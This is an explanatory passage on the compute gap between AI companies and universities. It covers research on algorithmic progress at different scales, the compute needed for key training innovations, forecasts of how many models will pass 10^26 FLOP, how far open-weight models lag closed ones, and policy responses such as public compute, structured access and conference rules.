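Companies publish less than they used to, so outsiders may learn of new methods late or never. Some methods also need resources that universities lack. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead on capabilities by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. A university group could copy the algorithm, but it wouldn't have millions of users to provide that feedback.

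Even a published method may do little for a small model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Lynch and Thompson co-wrote the study, and its results weaken an assumption in their *Meek Models* paper.

Gundlach and colleagues measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if the method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but using all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9 because some of them overlapped.

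Much of the missing progress seems to come from methods whose gains grow with scale. The team compared Transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of language model, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extended to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the trend gives these gains:

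| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

These results change the *Meek Models* forecast considerably. If the $1,000 developer gains only 1.4 times a year from better methods, while the large developer still gains 2.8 times, the gap peaks at 0.40 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it is 0.29 instead of 0.09. The small developer still catches up eventually, but much more slowly. The 1.4 figure is probably too pessimistic, since $1,000 pays for at least 10^20 FLOP, where methods help more than at 10^16.

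The headline figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. If the team trained it on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the run took roughly 10^17 FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the scale of the headline figure. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the fitted slope for LSTMs, which might improve with more careful tuning. Their study also doesn't cover 2024 or later.

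### Do small experiments predict large ones?

If a method's advantage grows with scale, a small test can understate its importance. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might even do worse than the alternatives in small models but better in large ones. A university that could test such a method only in small models would have good reason to drop it.

However, their own experiments are fairly encouraging on this point. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models small enough to train on one good GPU, because they compared several sizes. They also found that Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 scale almost identically, so testing those improvements on small models gives about the right answer for larger ones.

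Even comparing models across sizes can mislead. An influential scaling law published by OpenAI in 2020 led developers to make models too large for their training data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models used to derive the law, and to details such as which parameters were counted. Following the law did almost no harm at small scale, so nobody would have noticed a problem.

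Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asks how much compute it takes to develop a useful method. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the compute used for the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments | Hardware speed |
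|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 85 TFLOP/s |
| ZeRO (2020) | Splits training data structures among many GPUs | Negligible | 50,000 TFLOP/s |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention by using memory better | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2,540 TFLOP/s |

About half of the innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Eight H100s at 40% utilization could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in under four hours. ZeRO didn't require training a model to completion, but showing that the method worked on a large cluster required access to one.

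Barnett's figures omit failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm a method at scale, so each innovation took more compute than the table shows. However, researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully. The list covers only methods that reached open models, and none from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The trend is less favourable to universities than the average. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute, the requirement grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued to 2028, the median requirement would be about 10^24 FLOP, which would take eight H100s ten years. Universities could afford much of the research that led to today's models, but they may be able to afford less of the research behind future ones.

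### How many models will pass a fixed threshold?

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's forecast extrapolates investment, chip prices and the spread of compute across models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute for AI and divides it among models of different sizes.

| Date | Epoch AI, median scenario | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% interval |
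|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | About 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2027 | About 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| End of 2028 | – | 81 (45–148) |
| Start of 2030 | 235 | – |

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 ranges from 61 models if investment levels off to 528 if it booms. Nobody can yet score either forecast properly because many of the newest models have no compute estimate. Kumar and Manning expected two models to exceed the next threshold, 10^27 FLOP, by the end of 2026, with an interval of 0 to 5. The highest estimate so far is 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so no model is yet known to have passed it.

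Compute thresholds are fixed while the largest runs keep growing, so the rising totals don't mean that the frontier is becoming more accessible. A training run of 10^26 FLOP was a record in early 2025 and will be unremarkable by 2030. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to hold steady at 14 to 16 a year through 2028.

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models, and one company can release several. But their method implies a limit on how many developers can train at the largest scale. If the largest run uses half of all the compute used to train released models in a year, at most two developers can do a run that size. If it uses 5%, as many as 20 could. The share was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 and about 10% for the largest model of 2024. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to join, but Epoch AI's low scenario has only one or two developers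 still investing at the highest level.

A fixed compute threshold becomes affordable in time. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.5 times a year, the same run would cost around $30 million in four years. A national programme, and perhaps a very rich university, could pay for that. But in Epoch AI's median scenario, the leading company would be training on a cluster worth $200 billion by 2030.

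### How far behind are open-weight models?

Outsiders may not need to train a frontier model if they can download one that is nearly as good. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

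This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Other measures give longer lags:

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, index of many benchmarks, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, combined capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | 6–7 months |
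| *How far behind are open models?*, nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis, eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason for caution. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on its questions, and the score then overstates how well the model does on new problems. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

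For most university research, a lag of three or even six months is short. The median project in the author survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, so a group that starts with the best closed model may finish after an open one has caught up. Researchers can therefore learn something about systems close to the frontier from an interpretability study of an open model, if they can find enough GPUs to run it.

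The short lag doesn't support the *Meek Models* forecast, because Moonshot and Amazon are not small developers with $1,000 budgets. It shows that some well-funded companies give their models away. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies benefit commercially from open releases, which bring free testing and improvements from outsiders, make recruits easier to train and help to sell related products. A company that stopped seeing these benefits could stop releasing weights, and universities would have no say in the decision.

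### What to do about the gap

Governments could buy more GPUs for researchers, but to keep up with the frontier they would have to increase the compute for the largest public training run about fivefold every year. Besiroglu and colleagues have the narrower aim of using public compute for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as explaining and scrutinising large models, making them safer, and building open models for tropical diseases or languages with few speakers. They would also fund risky ideas that draw on other academic fields.

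Much of the research that companies neglect needs far less compute than a frontier run, so the size of the compute gap is not a strong objection to pursuing it. A better objection is that somebody has to decide which topics companies neglect, and those topics change. Large AI companies now do a good deal of safety and interpretability research themselves. Independent researchers would still be useful in those areas, because a company has a stake in the results of research on its own products.

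**Access for outside researchers and auditors.** Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend third-party audits and structured access, in which a company lets selected outsiders use a closed model under controlled conditions. Such access would cost far less than training a comparable model, and could include models more capable than any open one. It might also let researchers study things the public interface doesn't show, such as a model's internal activity or versions from before safety training.

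The company would control the terms, however, unless a law or an independent body set them. It could refuse access to critics or withdraw it after an embarrassing result. Companies also have a reason to share as little as possible, since rivals may learn from what they reveal. And even deep access to a finished model doesn't let anyone rerun its training with one thing changed.

*The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* (2026), a position paper at the ICML conference, proposes three changes to publishing rules: benchmark tracks for low-compute work, mandatory comparisons with lightweight methods, and standard reporting of compute and energy. Conferences could adopt all three without buying any GPUs. The reporting rules would also make it much easier to measure how much compute research uses.

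The paper also argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits are an incomplete solution. The growth rates support this, because a fixed budget falls further behind the largest runs every year. But conference rules can't close that gap either, since they only affect which work earns recognition. A low-compute track could also come to seem second-rate, which would hurt the researchers it was meant to help.

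**Leaving scale to industry.** Universities could instead leave very large training runs to industry. Besiroglu and colleagues don't recommend this, but they come close to the argument for it when they observe that small improvements in a well-explored area matter to companies but offer little new scientific insight. Barnett's results suggest that modest hardware has been enough for many important methods. At 2024 prices, the $140 million for one run of 10^26 FLOP would buy about 560 machines with eight H100s each, which could support hundreds of research groups for years.

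This is a strong argument against trying to match companies run for run, but a weaker one for staying small. The compute needed to develop new methods is rising faster than the compute a fixed budget can buy, and some effects show up only in larger models. Universities that gave up large-scale training altogether would also have fewer people who know how to do it, and a government or an independent auditor would need such people to check a company's claims.
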